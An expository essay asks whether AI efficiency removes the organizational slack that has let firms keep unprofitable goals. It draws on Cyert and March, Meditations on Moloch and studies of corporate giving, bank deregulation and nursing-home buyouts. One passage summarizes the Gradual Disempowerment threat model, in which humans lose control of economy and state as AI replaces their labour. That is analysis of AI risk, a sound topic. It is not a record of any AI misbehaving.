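# Whether AI efficiency erodes the organizational slack that shelters goals other than profit

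## Organizational slack and the argument that AI removes it

Organizational slack is what an organization has left after meeting the costs and payments necessary for its survival. A company with slack can pay its staff more than it has to, keep an unprofitable plant open for the sake of a town, or run a research laboratory whose results it may never sell. It can also get by while badly run. A company without slack can't do any of this for long, because it needs those resources to survive. Similarly, a state with no dangerous rival can pursue policies that add nothing to its power, which a state that fears for its existence often can't do.

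Since about 2014, some writers on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence have worried that AI will shrink this room for choice. They argue, roughly, that firms and states have been able to pursue goals other than profit and power partly because nobody was very efficient. Managers missed savings, buyers didn't shop around, and rivals were just as slow. If AI removes this inefficiency everywhere at once, competition will intensify, and an organization that spends on anything besides winning will lose ground to one that doesn't. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

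Efficiency saves a single firm money and so gives it more choice, which is an obvious reply to the argument that AI removes slack. But the reply may not hold for a whole industry. Explaining why requires some arithmetic, and first some definitions, because economists have several terms for the money in question and textbooks often confuse them. "Non-profit objective" here means any goal other than profit (for states, other than power) that an organization must give something up to pursue. The term does not refer to charities.

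### Slack, waste, rent and discretion

The idea of slack comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March. Economists at the time mostly treated a firm as a single decision-maker that knew everything relevant and maximized profit. Cyert and March thought this model might fit a small business run by its founder but fit a large corporation poorly. They described a corporation as a coalition of managers, shareholders, workers, suppliers and others who want different things and bargain over them. The coalition has several goals at once (production, inventory, sales, market share and profit) and accepts results that are good enough on each.

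To keep such a coalition together, the firm must pay every group at least enough to stop it from leaving. Cyert and March observed that firms usually pay more than that, and they defined organizational slack as the difference between the firm's total resources and the payments it needs to make. Their examples include dividends higher than shareholders insist on, wages above what workers would accept, and prices lower than the firm could charge. In the standard theory of competitive markets, slack is zero once the market has settled. Cyert and March regarded it as normal and even useful, because a firm that overpays everyone in good years can cut back in a bad one without losing anyone it needs.

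Three years later, Harvey Leibenstein of Harvard introduced a different idea, X-inefficiency, which is the gap between what a firm spends to produce its output and the lowest cost at which it could do so. Its causes include weak effort, poor management and outdated methods, which Leibenstein thought are more common where competition is too weak to force a change. X-inefficiency overlaps with slack, because a firm can by definition survive without its avoidable costs, but each can occur without the other. A firm with high prices and perfect cost control has slack but no X-inefficiency, while a badly run firm in a collapsing market has a great deal of X-inefficiency but no slack, and will probably close.

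Waste is also harder to identify than the definition suggests. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, replied to Leibenstein in 1976 that much of what looks like waste is people getting something they want, such as an easier pace, instead of the output the observer counts. Some waste does come from plain mistakes, but a manager who cuts "waste" from a department may be cutting somebody's goal. The loss to owners when managers and workers pursue their own ends is called agency cost, and owners can find it hard to tell apart from X-inefficiency.

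Rent, in economics, is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. A singer who would perform for 50 and gets 500 earns a rent of 450. A company with a patent earns rent on every unit it sells for more than it would need to charge. Slack often comes from rent, but the firm doesn't always keep the rent. If a mining company works an unusually rich seam and the landowner charges a royalty equal to the whole advantage, the landowner gets the rent and the company has no slack. A strong union or a few star employees can also capture the rent.

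Oliver Williamson's *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964) models managers who pursue a large staff, generous perks and money to invest as they please, provided that profit is high enough to keep shareholders from objecting. Managers decide how to use everything above that minimum. This managerial discretion depends on how closely the owners are watching as well as on how much money there is. Two firms with identical slack can use it completely differently if the owners of one collect all of it as dividends.

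The AI argument concerns the slightly broader idea of discretion over objectives, which is an organization's ability to choose a goal that makes it less competitive and still survive. It doesn't matter here whether a manager, a founder or a works council chooses the goal. Slack usually provides the resources to pursue it, and that slack exists partly because of economic rent and other people's inefficiency.

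### Four cases

A monopolist's basic research laboratory illustrates these distinctions. The company funds the laboratory from rent, and management exercises discretion in choosing to spend the money this way. The laboratory need not be X-inefficient, because it may do its research as cheaply as anyone could. Whether the research counts as a non-profit objective depends on whether the company expects it to be profitable. To the extent that it does, the laboratory is an investment like any other. Only the part of the budget that the company does not expect to recover draws on slack, and the company may not know which part that is.

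A family firm with no monopoly and no waste can still have slack if its owners accept a return of 4 where outside investors would want 6. A firm must pay its owners enough to keep them from pulling out, and this family requires less, so the firm has 2 more in slack than a listed rival with the same costs and prices. Rivals can't remove those 2 by becoming leaner, because the family provides them by accepting a lower return.

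A factory that employs 110 people for a job that 100 could do, without anyone noticing, is the pure case of X-inefficiency. The extra cost comes out of slack in the accounting sense, but nobody chose it, and nobody can redirect it until someone finds it. Cyert and March's point about bad years applies, because once orders fall, a manager starts looking and the firm discovers a reserve it didn't know it had. If the workers have known all along and like the easier day, Stigler's reading fits better, and the overstaffing serves their goal rather than the firm's.

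Finally, a retailer pays above the going wage and finds that its staff stay longer and serve customers better, so profit rises. This uses no slack, and the policy can survive very harsh competition as long as it remains profitable. Such firms therefore don't prove that business has room for conscience, though people often cite them as proof. They also make discretion hard to measure, because generosity that raises profit looks much the same from outside as generosity that lowers it.

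### A firm that sells at 100

Suppose a firm sells a product for 100 a unit. The lowest possible cost of making it is 80, and investors will take their money elsewhere unless they get 6. Slack is everything above 86, so it is 14. Say 5 of this goes to unintended waste and 3 to a goal the firm chose, perhaps keeping its plant in a town that would suffer without it. The remaining 6 is uncommitted and shows up as extra profit. The firm's books would record costs of 88 and a profit of 12.

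An AI system then finds and removes all of the waste. What happens next depends on the price.

| Situation | Price | Slack (price less 86) | Waste | Open to deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Waste gone, price holds | 100 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Waste gone, price falls to 95 | 95 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Waste gone, price falls to 86 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the price holds, the obvious reply is correct, and the firm has 14 to spend as it likes instead of 9. If rivals have also made savings and push the price down to 95, the firm has 9, the same as before. It can keep the plant in the town, though it has lost a reserve it could have drawn on in an emergency. At a price of 86, nothing remains and the plant has to be justified commercially. The amount open to choice rises by the waste the firm removes and falls by the drop in price. Efficiency by itself therefore widens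 choice. Competition narrows it by passing savings to buyers, but the firm ends up with less choice than it started with only if the price falls by more than the firm saved.

The price could fall by more than the firm saved if its rivals had been less efficient. If every rival had costs of 94, none could sell below 100 and still pay its investors, while our firm had costs of only 85 before the plant in the town. Its 14 of slack existed because its rivals were inefficient. Once AI brings all of their costs down to 80, any of them can sell at 86, and sooner or later one will. But the rivals may have had no waste, and the price may have been 100 because buyers couldn't easily compare offers, there were only two sellers, or a patent limited competition. In that case, removing waste from every firm would not directly lower the price unless AI also weakened whatever was keeping it high.

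A firm's own waste therefore uses up its slack, while its rivals' waste creates slack by keeping the price high. As a result, the best-run firms have the most slack to lose. A perfectly run company that was spending all 14 on things it believed in has nothing left for them when the price falls to 86. A company that was wasting all 14 had no slack to begin with, so it loses none.

AI will probably also lower the lowest attainable cost, which the example holds fixed at 80. Suppose it drops to 60 and the price settles at 70. A firm that uses the new methods has 4 of slack. A firm that keeps the old methods because it would rather employ people spends 80 to make something that sells for 70. Employing people cost it nothing extra when no machine could do the work, but now it costs an extra 20 a unit. The goal has become more expensive while the money available for goals has shrunk.

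A firm with no slack can still make a profit. At a price of 86 the investors still get their 6, but economic profit, the amount above what they could earn elsewhere, is gone. Workers still get the wage their skills command in other jobs, which may be high if those skills are scarce, and land and talent still earn rents. All of these people can spend their income on any cause they like, but the organization itself loses the means to pursue goals other than profit. This needn't happen at once, since a firm that banked its 6 a unit for ten years can run its plant at a loss for quite a while.

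### Five premises

Nobody seems to have written a canonical version of the argument. Assembled from the writers who come closest to it, it goes like this:

1. Organizations have pursued goals that cost them competitive strength.
2. Slack is what made this survivable.
3. Much of that slack came from friction and human inefficiency, the organizations' own and their rivals'.
4. AI removes the friction and the inefficiency.
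5. The result is tighter competitive selection, and not a surplus for organizations to spend.

If all five hold, organizations end up with less choice over their goals than they had. Friction here means anything that slows buyers, rivals, investors or staff in responding to a better offer. Competitive selection is the process by which fitter organizations grow while less fit ones shrink, change hands or fail. Its intensity is how fast a given cost disadvantage leads to lost market share or failure, which economists try to quantify with formal models.

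Each premise can hold in part, in which case the conclusion does too. The argument can work without slack reaching zero anywhere, but only if the goals in premise 2 really were costly. If most of the decent things firms do resemble the retailer's wages, firms had less discretion to lose than the argument implies, and there is less reason to fear tighter competition as such.

Premise 3 is the one people most often state carelessly. An organization's own inefficiency can protect the goals of people inside it from their superiors and owners. Someone can keep a project alive because head office doesn't know what it costs, or look after an old supplier because no one compares the invoices. The arithmetic seems to rule out this protection, since waste only reduces the money available, but it treats the firm as a unit, and Cyert and March's whole point was that it isn't one. The organization's goals,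 by contrast, are protected from the market by its competitors' inefficiency and by friction among its customers. AI could well remove the internal protection and leave the protection from the market. For example, a monopolist that installs excellent internal monitoring would have more money for the goals of whoever is at the top, but its departments would have far less room to pursue theirs.

Premise 4 also depends on the order of events. If AI makes internal operations more efficient before it changes how customers buy, firms will for a time have lower costs and unchanged prices, and so more slack than before. If it helps buyers compare offers before most firms have learned to use it, slack will shrink. The usual argument assumes that both effects occur and that the first is temporary. That might be right in the long run, but the long run could be a few quarters in one industry and decades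 in another.

Most of the disagreement, though, should be over premise 5, because anyone who replies that efficiency brings more money and so more choice is denying it. The argument for the premise is that any single firm gains from cutting costs whether or not the others do, but once all have cut, their relative positions are unchanged and the buyers have the savings. The economist Robert Frank calls this pattern a positional arms race and illustrates it with nations that buy bombs. Each buys more, the balance of power stays the same, and none of them can safely stop. His example supports the premise less than it seems to, since an arms race requires rivals who can hurt one another, and a firm whose customers have nowhere else to go has no such rivals.

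### Where the argument comes from

Most people in this discussion have read *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who took the name of a god of child sacrifice from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander collects situations in which competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they all value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest have to follow or disappear. In the end, everyone has the same relative position as before but has lost the thing they valued. In one example, rats on an island who stop making art and spend the time on food gradually replace the artists. In another, a garment manufacturer would like to pay his workers more but can't, because a competitor who paid less would undercut him.

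Alexander gives four reasons the world has not become like the island of starving rats. The first is *excess resources*. Creatures that find more food than they can eat have no need to fight over it, and he agrees with the economist Robin Hanson that humanity is living through an unusual period of such excess. *Physical limitations* also restrict some forms of exploitation, because even a brutal employer gets less work out of people who haven't slept. Under *utility maximization*, some competitions reward serving people. A coffee plantation has to please drinkers and attract pickers, so it cannot cut quality or wages without limit. Finally, *coordination* through governments, guilds, professional codes and other means lets competitors agree on rules and enforce them.

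He then argues that technology weakens each one. Machines don't sleep, and copying workers to create new ones would use up any surplus, much as a growing population eats up a good harvest. Once a robot can pick coffee, the plantation no longer needs to attract pickers, and Alexander says this removes all pressure to look after them. He is less sure about coordination, since better communication helps people organize, but he fears that it also helps them build systems that nobody can regulate afterwards.

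The slack in the five premises derives most obviously from excess resources, which are on Alexander's list, but inefficiency is not. By abundance he means a windfall, such as a whale carcass that sinks to hungry animals on the ocean floor, which has little to do with poor management. He treats competition that is too weak to force improvement, as in scientific publishing or the way the US Congress hands out corporate subsidies, as another trap, in which everyone involved can see the better arrangement but no one can move to it alone. This warning applies to slack too, since an organization may have money to spare but be unable to direct it at anything because its internal groups block one another. In a later essay on slack, he is much more favorable to loose competition. The claim that inefficiency shelters worthwhile goals therefore comes more from Cyert, March and Williamson than from *Meditations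 on Moloch*, and the writers on AI have mostly taken it for granted.

Early discussion of the essay already contained the main lines of dispute. Armstrong (2014), in *Moloch*, a short response on the forum LessWrong, denied that optimization must eliminate everything people value. He suggested that if a political party's best strategy is four parts fluff to one part substance, competition pushes parties towards that mixture and the substance survives. The commenter Dagon answered that intense competition forces entities to sacrifice ends other than winning, because anything spent on them makes losing more likely. The only escape Dagon saw was to become so rich that one could behave as though there were no competition. Dagon's argument is premise 2, and it is compatible with Armstrong's, because Armstrong's example is a value that helps its holder win, like the retailer's wages, while Dagon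 is talking about values that don't.

Armstrong also thought that information could help protect goals other than profit. If coffee drinkers learn that a plantation is using a harmful pesticide, the plantation suffers for it. This complicates the AI argument, because a buyer with a capable AI assistant can find out how a thing was made as easily as what it costs. Lower friction would then make some goals harder for firms to keep and others easier, depending on what buyers care about once they know. Another commenter, ChristianKl, objected that food companies had already lobbied for laws that stop activists from filming how they treat animals. Buyers who care enough to look are also not always willing to pay. Armstrong remarked that firms shed whatever is superfluous in order to stay competitive, and that economists generally approve. They approve because customers get the savings, which amount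 to a 14 per cent price cut when the price falls from 100 to 86.

A longer reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, finds Alexander too pessimistic for a different reason. It argues that he assumes people are completely selfish, and that a world where they are selfish only 95 per cent of the time can come out well. How much this helps depends on which people are unselfish. A manufacturer who is 5 per cent altruistic still has to match the prices of one who isn't, but altruistic customers, or investors who accept less profit, change which firms survive. So the objection has some force against Alexander's general picture of human life, but less when applied to an individual supplier.

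Kaj Sotala, commenting on Armstrong's post, summarized an argument he had made before he read Alexander. He argued that living things evolve costly features to cope with constraints, as polar bears grow fur against the cold, and lose those features when the constraint goes. Much of what people value in human nature may be a response to such constraints, and technology removes constraints. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has suggested that groups whose members share the same values may outcompete other groups because they coordinate better, and that AI may make this matter more. His suggestion fits Cyert and March's view that slack comes from the need to hold together a coalition of people who want different things. A company staffed largely by AI systems with a single set of instructions would have a much smaller coalition to hold together, and so fewer reasons to overpay anyone.

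*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the most developed recent treatment, argues that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and states through a series of small steps, without a sudden takeover by a machine. Its claim about firms is close to premise 5. Competitive pressure drives companies to hand work and decisions over to AI, and rivals displace those that resist. In the example's terms, refusing to adopt AI is itself a costly goal, and the companies that refuse are the ones making something for 80 that sells for 70.

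Kulveit and colleagues' main mechanism is different, however. They think large institutions have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the labour and the thinking, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and formal controls such as votes and consumer choice weaken too. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any job a person can. Once machines and data centres matter more to production than people do, society has less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power become more effective and harder to dislodge. Both arguments would apply even in an economy that had never had any slack.

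The two mechanisms threaten different goals. Loss of slack threatens activities that organizations kept up even though they lost money, while loss of dependence threatens activities they kept up because they made money. Alexander's example of a coffee plantation with a new robot illustrates loss of dependence, although people often cite his essay for loss of slack. One mechanism can also follow the other. Suppose an engineering company trains forty apprentices a year because it needs the skills, and AI then takes over most of the skilled work. The apprenticeships stop being profitable and become a non-profit objective, even though the company's goals haven't changed. They then last only as long as the company has slack and somebody who wants to spend it on apprentices. If the company closes the scheme the following year, an outside observer will find it hard to tell which mechanism was responsible,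 though a rise in its profit margin over the same period would be a reason to doubt that shrinking slack was the cause.

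## Evidence on what slack has sheltered in firms

According to the first two premises, organizations have pursued goals that made them less competitive, and slack let them survive. Both claims are about the past, so researchers can test them with historical data, but nobody can observe slack directly. A firm's accounts show its profit but not which payments it could have avoided, and an executive who gives company money to a good cause will usually say that the gift was good for business.

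Economists get around this by studying events that changed how much slack firms had, for reasons unrelated to how the firms wanted to use it. For example, a stock market bubble makes it cheaper for firms to raise money, and a new law can make takeovers harder. If the affected firms then change their behavior while similar unaffected firms do not, the change is a fair guide to what firms use extra slack for.

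These studies are decent evidence about what firms do with slack, but much weaker evidence about what happens when every rival becomes more efficient at once. Most of them examine changes in how much cash firms had or how closely owners watched them. Only the research on US bank deregulation examines a change in competition, and none of the studies involves AI.

### Spending on good causes

Firms with good social and environmental records tend to be more profitable. One explanation is that good behavior pays, in which case it needs no slack. Another is that profitable firms can afford it. *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman, 2012) argues for the second explanation, claiming that firms do good only when they have financial slack, meaning that they can easily raise money. In the paper's model, a firm divides its funds between productive capital and good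 works, and spends more on good works when it can raise money easily. The paper's data show the same pattern, but that could be because well-run firms are both easier to finance and better behaved.

To separate the two, they used the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when investors became willing to fund firms that had struggled to raise money. These firms' social records improved for a while relative to those of firms that had never had trouble. This supports premise 2, since the same firms behaved better when they had more money. It doesn't quite prove that the good works were costly, because a manager whose share price has just risen sharply may also be more optimistic about what good works will earn.

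Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, asked who inside the firm wanted this spending. In their model, a manager can put the firm's cash into productive investment, pay it out as dividends, or spend it on a good cause that gives the manager private satisfaction. How much the manager cares about the firm's payouts depends on an effective ownership stake:

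ω = α(1 − τ)(1 + η)

Here α is the fraction of the firm that the manager owns, τ is the tax rate on dividends and η is how closely shareholders monitor the manager. When ω rises, good causes cost the manager more personally, so the manager should spend less on them.

In 2003, the US government cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35 to 15 per cent, which raised ω for every manager who owned shares. Suppose a firm gives away a million dollars that it could have paid out. Executives who together own 0.3 per cent of the firm would lose 1,950 dollars after tax under the old rate and 2,550 under the new one. For executives with 0.1 per cent, the loss rises by only 200 dollars, which gives them little reason to cut back. For those with 2.1 per cent it rises by 4,200 dollars, but the model implies that people with large stakes were already wasting little. Cheng and colleagues therefore predicted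 the largest cuts in giving at firms whose executives owned moderate stakes.

They tested this on 503 US companies from the S&P 500, divided into thirds by how much of the firm its top five executives owned. (The percentages above are the median for each third.) They measured social responsibility with ratings from KLD, whose analysts counted each firm's strengths and concerns in areas such as the environment and employee relations. The score is strengths minus concerns, and the average firm scored between 0 and 1. By the end of 2004, scores in the middle third had fallen by 0.32 points more than in the low-ownership third (0.14 of a standard deviation) and by 0.49 points more than in the high-ownership third (0.22 of a standard deviation). The gap with the low-ownership firms was only weakly significant and had shrunk to 0.10 of a standard deviation by 2006, while the gap with the high-ownership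 firms had grown to 0.29.

It is a bit hard to believe that an extra 600 dollars per million changed how anybody ran a company of this size. The prediction also seems to have changed between drafts. Cheng, Hong and Shue (2012), summarizing an earlier draft under the same title, expected the tax cut to matter most where insiders owned little. The later model is sensible, but confirming a prediction that changed between drafts is weaker evidence than confirming one fixed in advance. In the result's favor, the version that Cheng, Hong and Shue published in 2023 adds that the market value of firms with moderate insider ownership rose relative to others after the tax cut, as it should if shareholders had been paying for things they didn't want.

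A separate test in the same paper is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the tax change. Shareholders at large US companies regularly vote on proposals to tighten governance, for instance by removing a takeover defense. Cheng and colleagues collected 5,262 of these proposals from 1997 to 2011 and compared firms where one narrowly passed with firms where one narrowly failed. A company where 51 per cent voted in favor is probably much like one where 49 per cent did, so the result of a close vote is nearly random. The votes don't bind management, but managers are much more likely to act on a proposal that passes. In the year of the vote, KLD scores grew by about 0.6 points less at firms where the proposal narrowly passed, a difference of a third of a standard deviation, or a little over half an item on the analysts' checklist.

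Both results concern the last dollars a firm spends on good causes, not the average dollar, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Much of what companies call social responsibility could be paying for itself, like the retailer's wages, and tighter oversight would leave that part alone. So premise 1 holds for some portion of corporate good works, but these data don't show how large that portion is. The ratings don't help much in estimating its dollar value. Among roughly 100 large firms, each extra point on the score was associated with about 7 per cent more in donations, but changes in a firm's score from year to year had no statistically clear relation to changes in its giving.

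Apple's record shows how easy it is to confuse losing slack with losing the wish to use it. Apple was among the highest-rated companies from 1991 to 1994, with scores between 4 and 6. Its score fell to 1 in 1996 and stayed well below its old level for most of the period to 2012. A lack of slack could explain the fall, since Apple was close to bankruptcy in the mid-1990s. But Steve Jobs also regained control at about that time, and he cut the company's social programs because he thought a company's job was to make and sell great products. Apple's rating didn't return to its old level even after the company became enormously profitable. Slack may be necessary for goals that cost money, but a company's leaders also have to want to pursue them.

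Evidence from cash windfalls is similar. A temporary US tax holiday led multinational companies to bring home about 300 billion dollars from foreign subsidiaries. According to *Do Repatriation Tax Holidays Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, firms that did so then improved their social records relative to firms that didn't, and the effect was larger at poorly governed firms and at firms that already had easy access to finance. The latter result is slightly at odds with Hong and colleagues, who saw the improvement in firms that had been short of money. Perhaps firms that have been short of money for years use a single windfall first for investments they had put off.

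Masulis and Reza (2022) take a darker view of corporate giving, treating it as a private benefit managers get from control. In their account, managers who want to keep giving avoid raising money from outsiders, especially lenders, who would monitor them, and prefer acquisitions they can pay for with the company's own cash. Shareholders lose from these distortions as well as from the donations. If this is right, a company's donations may be a poor sign of its concern for society.

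### Comfort

Slack doesn't have to serve any cause. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied what managers do when owners have less control over them. A takeover is one of the main threats to a manager who neglects profit, since a buyer can buy the company cheaply and replace its management. Over time, a number of US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder.

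Bertrand and Mullainathan used plant-level data to compare plants in the same local economy whose owners were under different takeover laws. This is possible because US takeover law follows the state where a company is incorporated, which is often not where its factories are. The comparison helps because states may pass these laws when local industry is already in trouble, which could distort a simple comparison of states before and after a law.

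Bertrand and Mullainathan found that when managers were protected, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, while productivity and profitability fell. Many economists had expected protected managers to buy other companies and expand for the sake of running something bigger. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded instead that managers may prefer a quiet life, in which they don't have to fight over pay, close a factory or open a new one.

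This complicates the example of a company that keeps a plant open for the sake of a town. In the data, a company that does so out of loyalty looks the same as one whose managers want to avoid a difficult meeting. The workers at the old plant benefit either way and may not care about the motive, but it matters for predicting what the company will do next. A manager who cares about the town might invest in a new plant there, while one who wants peace and quiet won't. The drop in new plants suggests that there were more managers of the second kind. The people who would have worked in those plants are easy to overlook because they never had the jobs.

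The fall in productivity also bears on premise 2. These firms spent their slack partly on things that made them weaker, and they could do so because a law had reduced the threat of a takeover. That is close to what the AI argument requires. But the threat of a takeover is a different pressure from competition by rivals with lower prices, and AI could change one without changing the other.

### Prejudice

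Slack can also pay for things that few people would defend. Until the mid-1970s, regulations limited American banks' entry into new markets, which protected the banks already there. States lifted these restrictions in different years over the next 25 years, so researchers can compare bank pay in states that had opened their markets with pay in states that hadn't yet.

Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that average pay for bank employees fell after deregulation. Banks had evidently been sharing their rents with staff, as people hope slack allows firms to do, but most of the benefit had gone to men, whose wages fell by about 12 per cent while women's fell by only 3 per cent. Women's pay relative to men's therefore rose by about a tenth. Part of the difference may reflect the more senior jobs that men held, although reserving those jobs for men would also have been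 discrimination.

The result fits the economist Gary Becker's old theory that prejudice costs employers money, because they turn down good workers who would have cost less. An employer therefore needs slack to indulge a prejudice. Black applied this theory to foreign trade in *Competition and Discrimination* (1999). If imports increase, women's relative pay should improve mainly in industries where firms had faced little competition, because firms in competitive industries shouldn't be able to discriminate even without imports.

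Bank deregulation also affected other industries, because more efficient banks made it easier to start companies, which then competed with existing ones for workers. Levine, Levkov and Rubinstein (2013) found in *Bank deregulation and racial inequality in America* that this raised the wages of black workers relative to white workers. The effect was strongest in states with more racial prejudice, where deregulation removed about a quarter of the racial wage gap within five years, according to *Racial Discrimination and Competition*, which reports the same research. Workplaces also became less segregated.

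Of all the studies, this one comes closest to the mechanism in the AI argument, because the pressure came from rival firms and not from owners. Competition weakened a goal that most people are glad to see go, but about three quarters of the gap remained after five years. Some of what remained surely had causes other than employers' prejudice, but competition may also take a long time to weaken a costly goal.

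Slack has paid for managers' comfort and a wage premium for men, as well as for the town plants and research laboratories that people who worry about losing it usually have in mind. In the banks, the wages that were unfair to women were also good wages that families depended on. So losing slack isn't bad in itself, and how bad it is depends on who was deciding how to spend the money. In these studies, the money often went to people close to the decision-makers, such as white-collar staff in the protected companies and men in the banks. Anyone who defends slack in general has to defend that pattern too, or explain why the next holders of slack would be more generous to outsiders.

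### Nursing homes

The strongest case for defending slack comes from a study of what happened when new owners removed it. Private equity firms buy companies mostly with borrowed money, which the companies themselves have to repay, and usually sell them within three to seven years. The fund's managers typically keep 20 per cent of the profit, so they have a strong incentive to find any money the previous owners left unclaimed.

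Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 128 deals in which private equity firms bought 1,674 American nursing homes. They compared these with other for-profit homes, using records of 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. About one in six of these patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving. After a buyout, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2 per cent of the average.

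But the homes also began to admit healthier patients after a buyout, which could hide any harm. To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a home nearby, with a median distance of 4.8 miles. People who happen to live nearer to a private equity home are more likely to end up in one, though they are about as healthy as everyone else. On this comparison, going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11 per cent of the average. That implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. (The figure of 20,150 that people often quote comes from an earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*.)

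Staffing changes explain some of the harm. The hours of nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the daily care, fell by about 3 per cent, while those of registered nurses, whose numbers regulators watch closely, rose by about 10 per cent. Gupta and colleagues use earlier research on staffing and mortality to estimate that the cut in daily care would raise the death rate by 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the effect they found. The cause of the rest is less clear, but the homes may have kept some patients longer than they needed to stay, since Medicare pays the full cost of only the first 20 days.

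The savings did not raise the homes' net income, because interest payments more than tripled and rent and management fees also rose. The Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, bought the chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about 6.3 billion dollars, roughly three quarters of it debt. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for 6.1 billion, and the homes then had to pay rent on them. The chain entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018. A buyout of this kind removes slack by increasing the payments a company can't avoid. Buyers of care got none of the savings, unlike in the case where rivals push the price down from 100 to 86, and Medicare paid about 8 per cent more per stay.

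Before the buyouts, some of this money had presumably been paying for care. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the previous owners may have felt bound by an unwritten bargain to provide decent care in return for public money. If so, they had a genuine goal other than profit, and people died as a result of its loss. But they might also have provided decent care for business reasons, since an owner who expects to run a home for thirty years has a reputation to protect. The study can't distinguish these motives. The buyouts also weren't random, so the same buyers might have done less damage in other homes. Still, among studies of this kind, it is the clearest evidence that slack has sheltered something people badly need.

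In other industries, researchers have found that private equity buyouts improved productivity, product quality and workplace safety. Gupta and colleagues think nursing homes are different because patients can't easily judge the care and the government pays most of the bill. Their results fit this explanation, since patients who went to a private equity home mainly because it was close did worst, while some others did slightly better there than they would have elsewhere.

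They also cite a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity owners increased nurse staffing where nursing homes faced a lot of competition and cut it where they faced little. This complicates the AI argument, which tends to treat pressure from owners and pressure from rivals as two forms of the same thing. Where homes had to compete for patients, good staffing was apparently profitable, so even an owner who cared only about the return had a reason to provide it.

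## How competition removes firms with costly goals

Competition took years to narrow the racial wage gap after bank deregulation. Its speed matters a great deal to the AI argument, because any firm with a costly goal is in some danger from rivals without one. If those rivals would need a century to displace the firm, it can keep the goal for the lifetimes of the people who chose it, but if they would need only four years, it has little choice but to give the goal up.

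### Survival without intention

Economists in 1950 usually explained firms' behavior by assuming that each one maximizes profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can do this when the future is uncertain, because any action may turn out well or badly. He proposed looking at results instead of motives. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the survivors were clever, greedy or lucky.

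To illustrate this, Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has gas stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are on that road, and a newcomer might think they had planned their route. If the gas stations move to another road, the traffic shifts there too, even though no driver has changed course.

He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and all employers tell a researcher that they don't adjust their workforces in response. Firms that happen to use less labor have lower costs than their competitors and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up with fewer workers for each machine. A commitment to keeping people employed could therefore disappear from an industry even if no manager abandoned it.

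To survive, though, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". A firm with inefficient rivals can therefore pursue a costly goal and still survive, which is the core of premise 3.

Alchian also gave luck a large role. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a company that has kept up an expensive tradition for a century may have been lucky, and its age is weak evidence that the tradition pays.

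The economist Edith Penrose asked what creates competition, if not entrepreneurs who want profit. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian replied that she had confused intended profits with realized profits, and that only realized profits decide which firms survive. He was right about that, but her question still matters for costly goals, because contented family firms can keep their customers until someone wants to take them.

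Milton Friedman went much further in a 1953 essay on economic method. He argued that a firm would prosper and expand if its behavior matched what a well-informed profit maximizer would do, even if it acted from habit or chance. Otherwise it would lose resources and survive only if outsiders kept adding more. He concluded that economists could treat all firms as profit maximizers. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that Alchian expected selection to produce firms that were better than their rivals, while Friedman expected it to produce the best possible ones. If Friedman was right, any firm that spends money on a costly goal will eventually fail unless an outsider keeps funding it.

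### What selection needs

Sidney Winter, then a doctoral student at Yale, examined Friedman's claim in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an industry and, as he recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. The two that matter most for costly goals are that firms keep behaving the same way long enough for selection to act on the behavior, and that the firms that make the most profit are the ones that grow.

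The need for stable behavior has a parallel in biology. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes a textbook definition that requires entities to reproduce, vary, pass on their characteristics and differ in fitness because of them. Firms vary and differ in profit, but inheritance is less certain. If a company treats its suppliers generously under one chief executive and squeezes them under the next, its losses in the generous years don't make generosity any rarer in the industry.

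Alchian thought imitation plays the role among firms that inheritance plays in biological evolution, because firms copy whatever successful firms have in common. Imitators often don't know which habit caused the success, so they might copy a rival's charitable giving along with its pricing. A costly practice could therefore spread for a while alongside a profitable one.

The condition that profitable firms grow can fail just as easily. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, managers who preferred a quiet life opened fewer plants when takeover laws protected them. An efficient firm run by such managers does not threaten less efficient competitors.

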